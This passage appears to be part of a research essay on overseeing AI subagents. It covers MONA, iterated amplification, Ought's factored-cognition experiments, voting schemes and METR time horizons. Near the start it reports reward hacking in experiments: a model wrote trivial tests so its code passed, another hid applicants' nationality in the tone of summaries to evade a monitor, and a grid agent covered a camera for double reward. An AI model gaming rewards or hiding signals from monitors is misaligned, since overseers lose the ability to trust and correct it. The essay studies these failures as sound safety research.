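The first term is the immediate reward. The second, *r*ᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which she makes without seeing how it turns out. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that look sensible to her, so it gains nothing from a long scheme she doesn't understand.

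Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then a poor program that passed them. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

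In the second setting, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Both versions of the model learned to avoid the monitor's penalty, but the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 applied for $5,000, the summary was favourable. For an English teacher with identical finances, the summary emphasised how little money she had left. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about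 as well as possible without using nationality.

This result is directly relevant to subagents because the first step passes a message to the second, much as one agent passes a report to another. A person who read the summaries would have found no forbidden words and would have had no reason to look for the second meaning in the messages.

The third setting was a small grid in which a simple program pushed blocks into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task when one block went in. If the program could plan far enough ahead, it used one block to cover the camera and then pushed both into the hole for a double reward. The program pushed in a single block and stopped when it had MONA's one-step horizon.

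A further experiment with the loans shows how easily a developer could undo the protection. Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval, instead of having a model rate the summary. Nationality became a factor again, because the summary writer learned what tone would influence the frozen copy. For the protection to hold, approval has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer before its results are known.

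K2.5's training is rather similar to this failed variant. Its subagents are frozen, and its parent learns which instructions lead them to a good final result. Applying MONA to such a system would mean rewarding the parent for instructions that an overseer approves before any subagent runs. MONA's experiments involved no trees of agents, so it is not yet known whether this would work.

The method can also penalize good actions that an overseer mistakes for bad ones. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think the dangers are still limited. They also built all three settings to contain a tempting hack.

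MONA also doesn't stop a single bad step from being approved. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised the ten tests and returned their answers from a list. *MONA* recommends making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately, which leaves the problem of how to divide the work.

### Two early tests

The 2018 experiments with iterated amplification used five small problems whose correct answers were easy to compute. Christiano and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm to replace the human overseer.

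| Data | Question | Divisions the overseer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A way of shuffling 64 items | Where is an item after many shuffles? | 7,000 |
| 64 variables defined from one another | What is the value of one variable? | 6,000 |
| Separate groups of linked points | What label does a point's group have? | 20,000 |
| A network of 64 points | How far is one point from another? | 24,000 |
| A table of values | What do the entries that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

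To find where card 7 is after 40 shuffles, for example, the overseer asks X where it is after 20. If X's answer is position 31, the overseer asks where a card in position 31 goes after another 20. The overseer never has to follow all 40 shuffles, and X eventually learns to answer the whole question at once.

X learned all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But that model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 divisions per task. This is good evidence that the training loop can work when someone knows how to divide the problem. It isn't evidence that people can divide real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, because the overseer was an algorithm. An algorithm also can't be flattered or misled,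 so the experiment didn't test whether a human overseer would be.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used feedback from real people to train versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries until one remained. To reduce the loss of context, the program also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level.

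The researchers had people write example summaries and choose the better of two summaries written by the model. A person judging a higher-level summary read the lower-level summaries it was based on instead of the book. The researchers estimated that collecting the same feedback from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

Each summary was a separate training task, and no reward passed from one part of the tree to another, so the model could not earn reward by writing a passage summary that would make the next level's work look better. In this respect, the training resembled MONA.

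For the final test, OpenAI took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes got. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

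Dividing the work caused some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A detail that matters only 300 pages later may also never reach the final summary. During training, raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so they could approve the summaries at every level and still miss the omission. Full-book summaries scored much lower than the individual steps.

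People could still trace an isolated claim back through the tree to the original page, which helps oversight, and they could use the tree to guide work they had no time to check in full. The experiment showed that people can supervise a divided task with reasonable effort, though the results were often mediocre.

Neither test completed the cycle that the safety argument describes. The 2018 system distilled its answers into one model but had no human overseer, while the 2021 system learned from people but never distilled the tree into a model that could summarise a book in one go. A test that combined learning from people with distillation would give much better evidence of whether trust is preserved.

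### Dividing until each result can be checked

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adapts the idea to today's agents. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework in which AI agents delegate parts of a task to other agents, and sometimes to people. Under a rule called contract-first decomposition, an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent has to divide the task further, until each piece fits an available check such as a formal proof or an automated test.

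*DelegateEval (2026)*, a paper on evaluating platforms for AI agents, concludes that whoever divides a task should decide in advance how to show that each part is complete.

HCH relies on a trusted person to make the answer safe, and keeps the parts small so that this person can do them. Contract-first decomposition relies on checking the work instead, so it can use workers that nobody trusts. It therefore suits a market of unfamiliar agents much better, but it works only where good checks exist.

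Smaller parts aren't always easier to verify. For example, an agent given the claim that erosion will not endanger a bridge's piers within fifty years could separate out the arithmetic in the survey tables, which a script can check, and the survey dates, which anyone can look up. That leaves the assumption that the river will behave as it has in the past. The agent can divide that assumption into parts about rainfall, upstream dams and dredging, but each part still contains a guess about the next fifty years.

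The rule has no stopping point. Elsewhere, Tomašev and colleagues suggest ways of handling a part that can't be checked precisely. A parent can give open-ended work to an agent with a strong record, pay for close human oversight, or assign the part to a person from the start. An outside auditor or a panel of experts can also judge the result. All of these replace a precise check with someone's judgement, so they reduce the original problem without solving it.

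Another proposal, for subjective work in a market, is a system of deposits and challenges. The worker puts up money, and its result counts as correct unless the parent disputes it within a set period. An expert panel settles any dispute. This could deter careless work, but the parent has to notice the problem first. An error about erosion might take decades to appear. By then the main penalty would be damage to the agent's reputation, and the agent may no longer exist.

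Long chains of delegation make this harder. If A hires B and B hires C, A usually checks B's work and looks for a signed record that B checked C's. If B signed off on a guess about the river, the record shows who approved the guess but doesn't make it more certain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at certain points in the chain, an agent should either take full responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the human for new authority.

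The decision stays with the human only if the work stops, and that requires doubts to reach her. In the 2018 experiments, the overseer returned a question mark instead of an answer when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive. An agent that reads the bridge report could likewise return a question mark about the river. The official's page would then list the findings that someone had checked and mark the assumption about the next fifty years as impossible to check.

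## Can hard problems be solved by workers who each see only a part?

Iterated amplification assumes that hard tasks can be divided into easier ones. In a thought experiment by Ought, each person has only 15 minutes but can call on 100 copies of herself. If each copy calls on 100 more, together they could spend about 2,500 hours on a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, but none of them would have more than 15 minutes to understand any of it.

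Researchers have tried much smaller versions with people and no machine learning. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the aim is to learn whether iterated amplification and related approaches are viable.

### Ten minutes and someone else's notes

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment from autumn 2018. They recruited 103 volunteer programmers to take turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require an insight and a working program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

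The first player received only the problem. After ten minutes, the next player took over a shared notes document and code editor. The relay continued until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The players solved four of the 40 problems they started. A single player would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for each problem. The players spent 48 hours altogether, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but they spread that time unevenly. Fifteen of the problems had five players or fewer, so it is unknown whether those relays would have succeeded with more time. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

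The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it. They made a lot of progress, but one line of code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the error remained when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes. On another problem, the answer after 13 attempts was within a hundred-millionth of the correct value, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

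One player later recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which any programmer could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

These results don't transfer easily to subagents. A language model can take in ten pages of notes in seconds, so it largely avoids the players' most obvious difficulty. The players could also see everything their predecessors had written, so the experiment limited their time much more than their information. And they worked in a chain, whereas a task tree lets many workers take separate parts. Goldhaber himself thinks the results show little about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures.

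### Judging a film review from short quotes

A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), limited the information directly. An expert employed by Ought read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert, then wrote a claim about the review that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert argued for the claim either way, using subclaims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

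The judges assessed one step at a time and didn't read the review. A step was either a subclaim with its quotes or the main claim with its subclaims, and each judge estimated how likely the claim was to be true on that evidence. At least four people judged every step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates, with a low percentile giving more weight to the doubters, and the step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold. The main claim passed only if every step did.

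| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges could therefore detect some bad arguments without reading the text. But Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data, aiming to accept few false claims. With another reasonable choice, the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the share of correct verdicts in the last row falls below 60%, not far above chance. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards believing what they were told. The results also don't show whether judges did better with the subclaims than with quotes alone.

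At that second setting, nine false claims passed. Ought found that in eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that a necessary piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. They didn't establish that he was excited because of the politics, and in fact he cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could argue only in quotes from the review, and no quote showed the gap.

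Elsewhere, the rest of the review cancelled the meaning of a quote. One false claim described a group of characters as high-school activists, on the strength of quotes that called them "rich kids" and "brats". Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, and one of them was a college graduate. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the whole text, Ought describes such cases as

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

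Someone who has only the quote would think the claim more likely than not to be true, while someone who has read the review would think it very unlikely. The second expert had 200 characters for a rebuttal, but the hints about the ages of the people in the story could be scattered over a review of about 5,000 characters.

The same limit affected true claims. A critic may praise a film through a paragraph of scene descriptions, none of which is praise by itself. Twelve true claims failed, six of them because the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. Ought expected that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but had not yet tried either.

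Film reviews are short, and the claims stayed close to the text, so results could well be worse on harder questions. But a subagent that reads 25 pages has far more to work with than a judge with 200 characters of quotes on each side.

### A fault in two distant chapters

The report on the road bridge could contain the same sort of fault. Suppose the chapter on the steel and concrete notes, on page 118, that the bearings between the deck and the piers have rusted solid but, correctly, that they still carry the weight. On page 190, the foundations chapter includes a calculation that the piers will stand even if the river removes two metres of its bed. The calculation relies on an assumption, given in a footnote, that the deck slides freely on its bearings.

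A bridge deck gets longer in hot weather. If it can't slide, it pushes the tops of the piers sideways, and these piers will have lost some of the ground that would resist the push. An engineer who reads both pages might quickly notice that the calculation doesn't apply to this bridge.

In the tree, one reader gets page 118 and another gets page 190. The first correctly finds that the steel and concrete are in the condition the report describes, and the second correctly finds that the survey data support the claim about erosion. Neither has a reason to mention the bearings in its half page, so the agents above them may never receive the two facts that matter.

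This is worse than the missing lorry weight because it was harder to predict. Every load calculation uses such a figure, so a careful parent agent could have predicted that the girder agent would need it. To predict that the erosion reader needed to know about rust on the bearings, the parent would have had to read both chapters closely, which is the work it was delegating.

A 300-page report has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of pages. Twelve readers with 25 pages each see only 3,600 of these pairs, or 8%. The pages in most pairs are unrelated, so the tree doesn't miss 92% of the faults. But to cover every pair, the parent would need a reader for each combination of two shares. That means 66 readers with 50 pages each, or 3,300 pages of reading instead of 300, and they could still miss a fault that involves three shares.

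Some AI safety researchers think that much of human expertise depends on this kind of chance encounter. An engineer can't list everything she knows about bearings, because she recalls each detail only when something prompts it. She might say nothing for most of a design meeting, then stop a colleague because she has tried his idea and it failed. A worker in a task tree has already submitted its answer and finished by the time anyone mentions the detail that would have prompted it to object.

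The parent could reduce the problem by telling each reader to list everything its pages assume about the rest of the bridge, along with any defect it finds, however minor. Another agent could then compare the lists and match the footnote with the rusted bearings. This would take little work, and I would expect it to catch the fault here because the engineers wrote their assumption down. If they had left it unstated, the reader would have to notice that something was missing, which is where Ought's judges failed most often.

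Alternatively, the harness could keep all twelve readers running and show each one the others' findings as they come in. The reader with page 118 could then object when it learned what the foundations chapter assumes. But every reader's context would hold a growing record of the whole project, and so would be far from minimal.

### Who finds the right division?

Someone has to think of such remedies, and they differ from one problem to the next. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, deals with the general difficulty. An interface here is the point where two parts of a system or organisation exchange what they need. Wentworth considers good interfaces scarce and sees their scarcity as a bottleneck in creating markets.

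In factored cognition, finding the right division may be most of the problem. Once someone has found parts that people can do separately, the rest is often routine, but whoever finds them usually understands the problem well already. Assembly lines prove that good divisions exist for some work, but a safety method that relies on division needs them for nearly all work, including every subproblem that comes up. One important subproblem that nobody can divide may spoil the answer.

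This difficulty is common in everyday business. A company owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Both want a good contract, and owners and lawyers have had centuries to improve how they work together. Still, an owner who was also an expert in contract law would probably get a better contract, because she would notice when a clause affected a plan she wouldn't have thought to mention to a lawyer.

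Supporters of factored cognition can reply that models are able to learn how to divide problems. In the crafting game that Gandhi and colleagues used, agents learned through training to split up items with deeper recipes than any they had practised on. A developer who has found a method that works can also give it to a million agents, without teaching each one separately as a company must with its employees. The relay volunteers had no agreed method, and most of them worked on only a few problems.

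This is a good reply for problems with a checkable answer, such as those in the game. But factored cognition was meant for questions whose answers people can't easily check, so there is no reliable score to train on. A developer could train a tree on old reports about bridges that later failed, where investigators know what the engineers missed. The tree might learn a general habit of comparing assumptions across chapters, or only learn to look for the faults that brought down those bridges.

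Another reply is that the experiments were very small. The arguments about film reviews had about four steps each, and the relay took 48 hours of work, compared with 2,500 hours in Ought's thought experiment, which had only two levels. A tree with a million workers could try several ways of dividing a problem at once, have other workers criticise them, and spend nearly all of its effort on checking.

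I find this argument convincing for the 41-player relay, since a large tree could assign a worker to every line of the program. It is less convincing for the bearings, because a shortage of readers wasn't the reason the two pages stayed apart. A tree that tries ten divisions also has to recognise the best one, which takes some of the understanding that dividing the work was supposed to make unnecessary. So the small experiments are weak evidence against very large trees, but they don't suggest that size would solve this part of the problem.

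### When notes are not enough

Some long tasks are hard to hand over. One test is to imagine that the person in charge leaves halfway through and a capable stranger takes over after a short talk with her and a look at her notes. Many long tasks would continue smoothly. But the chief designer of a bridge may have spent two years learning why the team gave up an earlier design, which soil samples look doubtful, and how a change to one pier would affect the others. Her successor could read the files in a week and still need months to become as useful.

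Better notes would help. One reader of the relay results suggested that every few turns, a player should only organise the notes for later players. Some players had already done this unprompted, and others had begun to label entries so that later players would know what to skip. The writer of the notes still has to guess what later players will need, as a parent agent does when it writes an instruction.

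Subagents read faster than the designer's successor and have the advantage of broad engineering knowledge from their training, but they know nothing specific to this project. The more a task depends on the project's details and the connections between them, the longer the notes have to be, until the subagent has nearly the whole context again.

### What large organisations show

People do divide very hard work. Companies build modern cars even though no single engineer understands every part. Goldhaber and Evans note that separate groups can develop the engine, battery and steering of an electric car, but they point out that the members of an ordinary team know what the whole task is. Under factored cognition, someone should be able to solve a piece of a physics problem without knowing that it has anything to do with physics.

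The success of large organisations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that hard problems can be solved in small pieces. A hundred people can match one expert if she is among them and does all the work. To show that small pieces are enough, an organisation would have to succeed without anyone doing a large share of the thinking, but engineers often spend years on the same project. If a company replaced a ten-person bridge design team with a hundred people who each worked a tenth as long, they would probably fail to design the bridge, even though the total working hours would be the same.

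Members of a good team also explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge overlaps. A pier designer who learns that the steel will be late may suggest a different deck, because she knows what the bridge is for and what her colleagues can change. She can also tell her manager that the work has been split in the wrong place. A subagent that has only 25 pages and a question has too little information to do either.

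In other respects, human organisations are at a disadvantage. Employees compete for credit and budgets, hide their mistakes, and use the same words for different things. Copies of one model have no careers to protect, and their shared training should make it easier for them to understand each other. They keep that shared background even when they are given minimal context. For example, every reader in the tree may know that stuck bearings can push a pier sideways, and lack only the fact that these bearings are stuck.

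How much the missing facts matter depends on the question. Checking the arithmetic in an erosion table takes little knowledge of the rest of the bridge, but judging the whole bridge can depend on a detail from any chapter. An engineering firm can have a senior engineer read the complete report before anyone signs it, and she would have a fair chance of connecting page 118 with page 190. A developer could add an agent to do the same job, but it would need all 300 pages in its context.

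## Do errors build up as a task is cut more finely?

Even in a good division, every part is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a task has *s* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps fail independently and nobody corrects a mistake, the chance that the first two are both right is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all of them are right is

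$$P = p^s.$$

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right is about 0.00004, or one success in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it is still only 37%. A model that answers 99 out of 100 separate test questions correctly can therefore fail almost every time on a long chain of equally easy ones.

The formula gives the same result whether one agent does all 1,000 steps or ten subagents do 100 each, so dividing the work doesn't by itself cause this decline. Division adds errors when it adds steps, such as copying a result into the next agent's instruction, or when it takes away something an agent needed. It can also prevent errors by keeping each context short.

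Agents could correct their mistakes along the way, but they often don't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed agent runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents catch a mistake in time.

### Voting on every step

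A harness can also correct mistakes by giving the same step to several copies of a model and accepting the first answer that leads every other answer by *k* votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and worked out how it scales. They assumed that the votes are independent and, as the worst case, that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer.

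To see how likely the right answer is to win, take any series of votes that ends with it *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The mirror image ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. It has *k* fewer right votes and *k* more wrong ones, so its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times that of the original. Every series has such a mirror image, so the two answers' total chances of winning differ by the same factor. Since those chances add up to 1,

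$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, about one step in a million goes wrong, and 1,000 steps all succeed with probability 0.999.

Longer tasks need only a slightly larger *k*, because each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step 99 times rarer. A lead of four gives the same 0.999 chance of success for 99,000 steps, and a lead of five gives it for nearly ten million. In general, *k* grows with the logarithm of *s*.

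Voting takes few model calls per step when the model is usually right. Each vote moves the right answer's lead by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. At *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, that is 3.06 votes per step, or 3,060 model calls for 1,000 steps. The copies can answer at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The number of votes rises steeply when the model is right only slightly more than half the time. At *p* = 0.6, the same reliability over 1,000 steps requires a lead of 34 and about 170 votes per step.

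Small steps also make voting practical, because votes help only if copies give the same answer. Two copies that each write out 1,000 moves will rarely produce the same list. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, voting on *m* steps at a time instead of one multiplies the cost by about 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. At *p* = 0.99, the cost rises 2.7 times for 100 steps and 23,000 times for 1,000. If their assumptions hold, the finest division is the cheapest way to reach a given reliability.

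### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models could usually write out the solution for five or six discs, but their success rate fell to zero with more discs.

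In this experiment, a separate subagent made each move. Each subagent was a single model call without tools, given the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returned its move and the new position, which the harness passed to the next subagent. The strategy was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns between, to make the only legal move with another disc.

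The researchers first measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps and estimated what each model would cost for the full run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors and so would have needed fewer votes, but its higher cost per step outweighed that saving.

They set *k* to 3 and discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or didn't follow the required format exactly. Long or malformed answers tended to come from confused reasoning. The error rate was around one in a thousand for shorter answers but rose to about one in ten beyond 700 tokens. In one discarded answer, the model misread a stack of discs and then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

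The system made every move correctly. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in all. If each answer had been 256 tokens, the length of the shortest one in the first round, the output would have come to about 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the same puzzle at almost no cost, but they wanted to know whether language models could carry out a very long task reliably.

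### What the puzzle made easy

The researchers divided the task into moves and supplied the strategy, and every step was of the same kind. The position of the discs also contains everything that matters about the earlier moves, so a subagent given minimal context loses no relevant information.

The bridge report has no such summary. A hundred copies that read the foundations calculation on page 190, but not the note about the rusted bearings on page 118, could vote unanimously to approve the calculation. Their answers would also be half a page long and worded differently, so another model would have to judge which ones agree.

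Meyerson and colleagues began to address the first problem, how to divide a task, by having agents propose ways to split a multiplication into smaller parts and vote on them. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% accuracy for six-digit numbers. But multiplication is an easy test of whether agents can divide a task, because the standard way to split it up is already taught in schools.

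### When copies share a mistake

Votes are independent only if one copy's mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another. If errors in the Hanoi run had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two of the million steps. The number was much higher with lenient treatment of long and malformed answers, and the strict rules for discarding answers reduced it.

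Step 10,241 took 18 votes. Some copies mistook the disc at the bottom of a stack for the one on top and made an illegal move. They recorded the resulting position in two ways, so this one mistake divided its votes between two answers. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) includes a proof that when the answer with the most votes wins, merging wrong answers into one can never help the right answer. The right answer kept pulling ahead when the researchers drew more votes, so it might have won even if the wrong votes had all gone to one answer, but a shared mistake won't always split its votes.

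A more serious problem arises when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. Suppose that in a task of 1,000 steps, 990 are ordinary, with *p* = 0.99. On the other ten, a copy gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The formula still applies, but (1 − *p*)/*p* is now 1.5 on those ten steps, so the odds that the wrong answer wins grow with every extra vote of lead required.

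| Lead required | One hard step right | All 990 ordinary steps right | All ten hard steps right | Average accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 40% | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 23% | 0.999 | 0.0000004 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 12% | above 0.999999 | 0.0000000005 | 99.1% |

With a lead of three, voting almost eliminates errors on the ordinary steps and raises the average accuracy, but the whole task still has almost no chance of success. Someone who looked only at the average could think the system was working. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that, as the number of majority votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which the model is wrong more often than right, plus half of any exact ties. Here that share is 1%, which has little effect on the score in a test of separate questions but is enough to make a chain of 1,000 steps fail.

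In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this pattern in a real test. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 15 pieces on each side, the solution takes 255 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, they supplied the strategy, each model call made one move, and an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. They also tested their own method, LEAD, which gives the model a little more context on difficult moves.

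| Pieces on each side | GPT-5.2 with voting | GPT-5.2 with LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 0% | 80% |

The success rates with voting vary erratically because they depend on whether the puzzle contains a position that the model usually gets wrong. A typical mistake was adding an extra blue piece when copying a long row of them. A method that had completed a million steps of one kind of task could therefore fail on a few hundred steps of another.

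LEAD first collects several separate answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting from the current position or the previous one. The harness discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made and counts votes among the rest. The extra moves help because the model is often more likely to get a hard move right when it starts from an earlier position. With 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

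In this puzzle, then, one-move contexts were too small. With 15 pieces, LEAD used about 5.6 times as many tokens as plain voting. It can also miss a shared mistake if the first answers all agree on it. This happened so often with 17 pieces that Pushkin and Abbé drew 70 answers per move instead of 17, to make a false consensus less likely.

Correlated errors also weaken votes when the model usually prefers the right answer. If the errors of *N* voters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth about

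$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which also reports that giving the voters different reasoning strategies was no remedy in competition mathematics. At 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. But *Odds Law* (2026) adds that voting still converges on the truth, only more slowly, if the shared influence never makes the right answer less likely than not.

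Mixing different models could help, since the models Pushkin and Abbé tested had largely different hard steps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that models share errors, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models in the group may explain some of this gap. A program can easily detect an illegal move in a puzzle, but a shared misunderstanding of the law may look like agreement among experts.

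### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

On ordinary work, nobody can count an agent's steps so neatly. The research organisation METR measures time horizons instead: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observed that METR's results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time. This is *pˢ* with minutes in place of steps. If *T* is the time horizon at 50% success, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

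$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

If an agent's failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of 59 minutes, which implies a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute. At that rate, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, close to the 15 that METR measured, and its 99% horizon would be 51 seconds. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

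In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve,

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}},$$

where *λ* sets the overall timescale. The failure rate is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls during the task if *κ* is lower. All the models had values below 1, mostly around 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a value of 0.6 raises the chance of completing a two-hour task from 25% to 35%, but it cuts the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to about three. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons 20 times as long as this one does, so Ord considers them deeply uncertain.

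If agents become less likely to fail as they get to know a task, dividing it adds risk because each new subagent starts again at the riskiest point. But dividing the task can help if mistakes accumulate in an agent's context, since a new subagent can start without them.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can't settle this. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easier half, so the combined failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

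Zhao therefore looked at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the rate falls during the task, both runs should succeed less often than the single longer run, and if it rises, more often. The results pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, and did not clearly point to a falling rate for any model.

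This is weak evidence that mistakes accumulate. In METR's later release, the sign of a rising rate disappeared for the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The same pattern could also come from errors shared between runs, or from tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To separate these explanations, researchers would need repeated runs of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

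## Do subagents produce better work than a single agent?

We can't tell from METR's data whether mistakes accumulate in an agent's context, but agents do seem to perform worse when their context is full. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subagents vs Agent Skills* by adding descriptions of tools the task didn't require. Accuracy fell as they added more, but it fell less for agents that gave parts of the work to subagents than for agents that did everything in one context.

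They link the decline to attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Attention can carry only a limited amount of information across a long input. If so, the decline depends on the peak context, the longest context any one agent has to handle, rather than the total number of tokens. In the bridge example, dividing the work lowers the peak from more than 300 pages to just over 25.

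Yuan and colleagues found that in low-scoring runs on research and everyday tasks, single agents often stopped before checking their work, apparently because they had lost track of the remaining steps.

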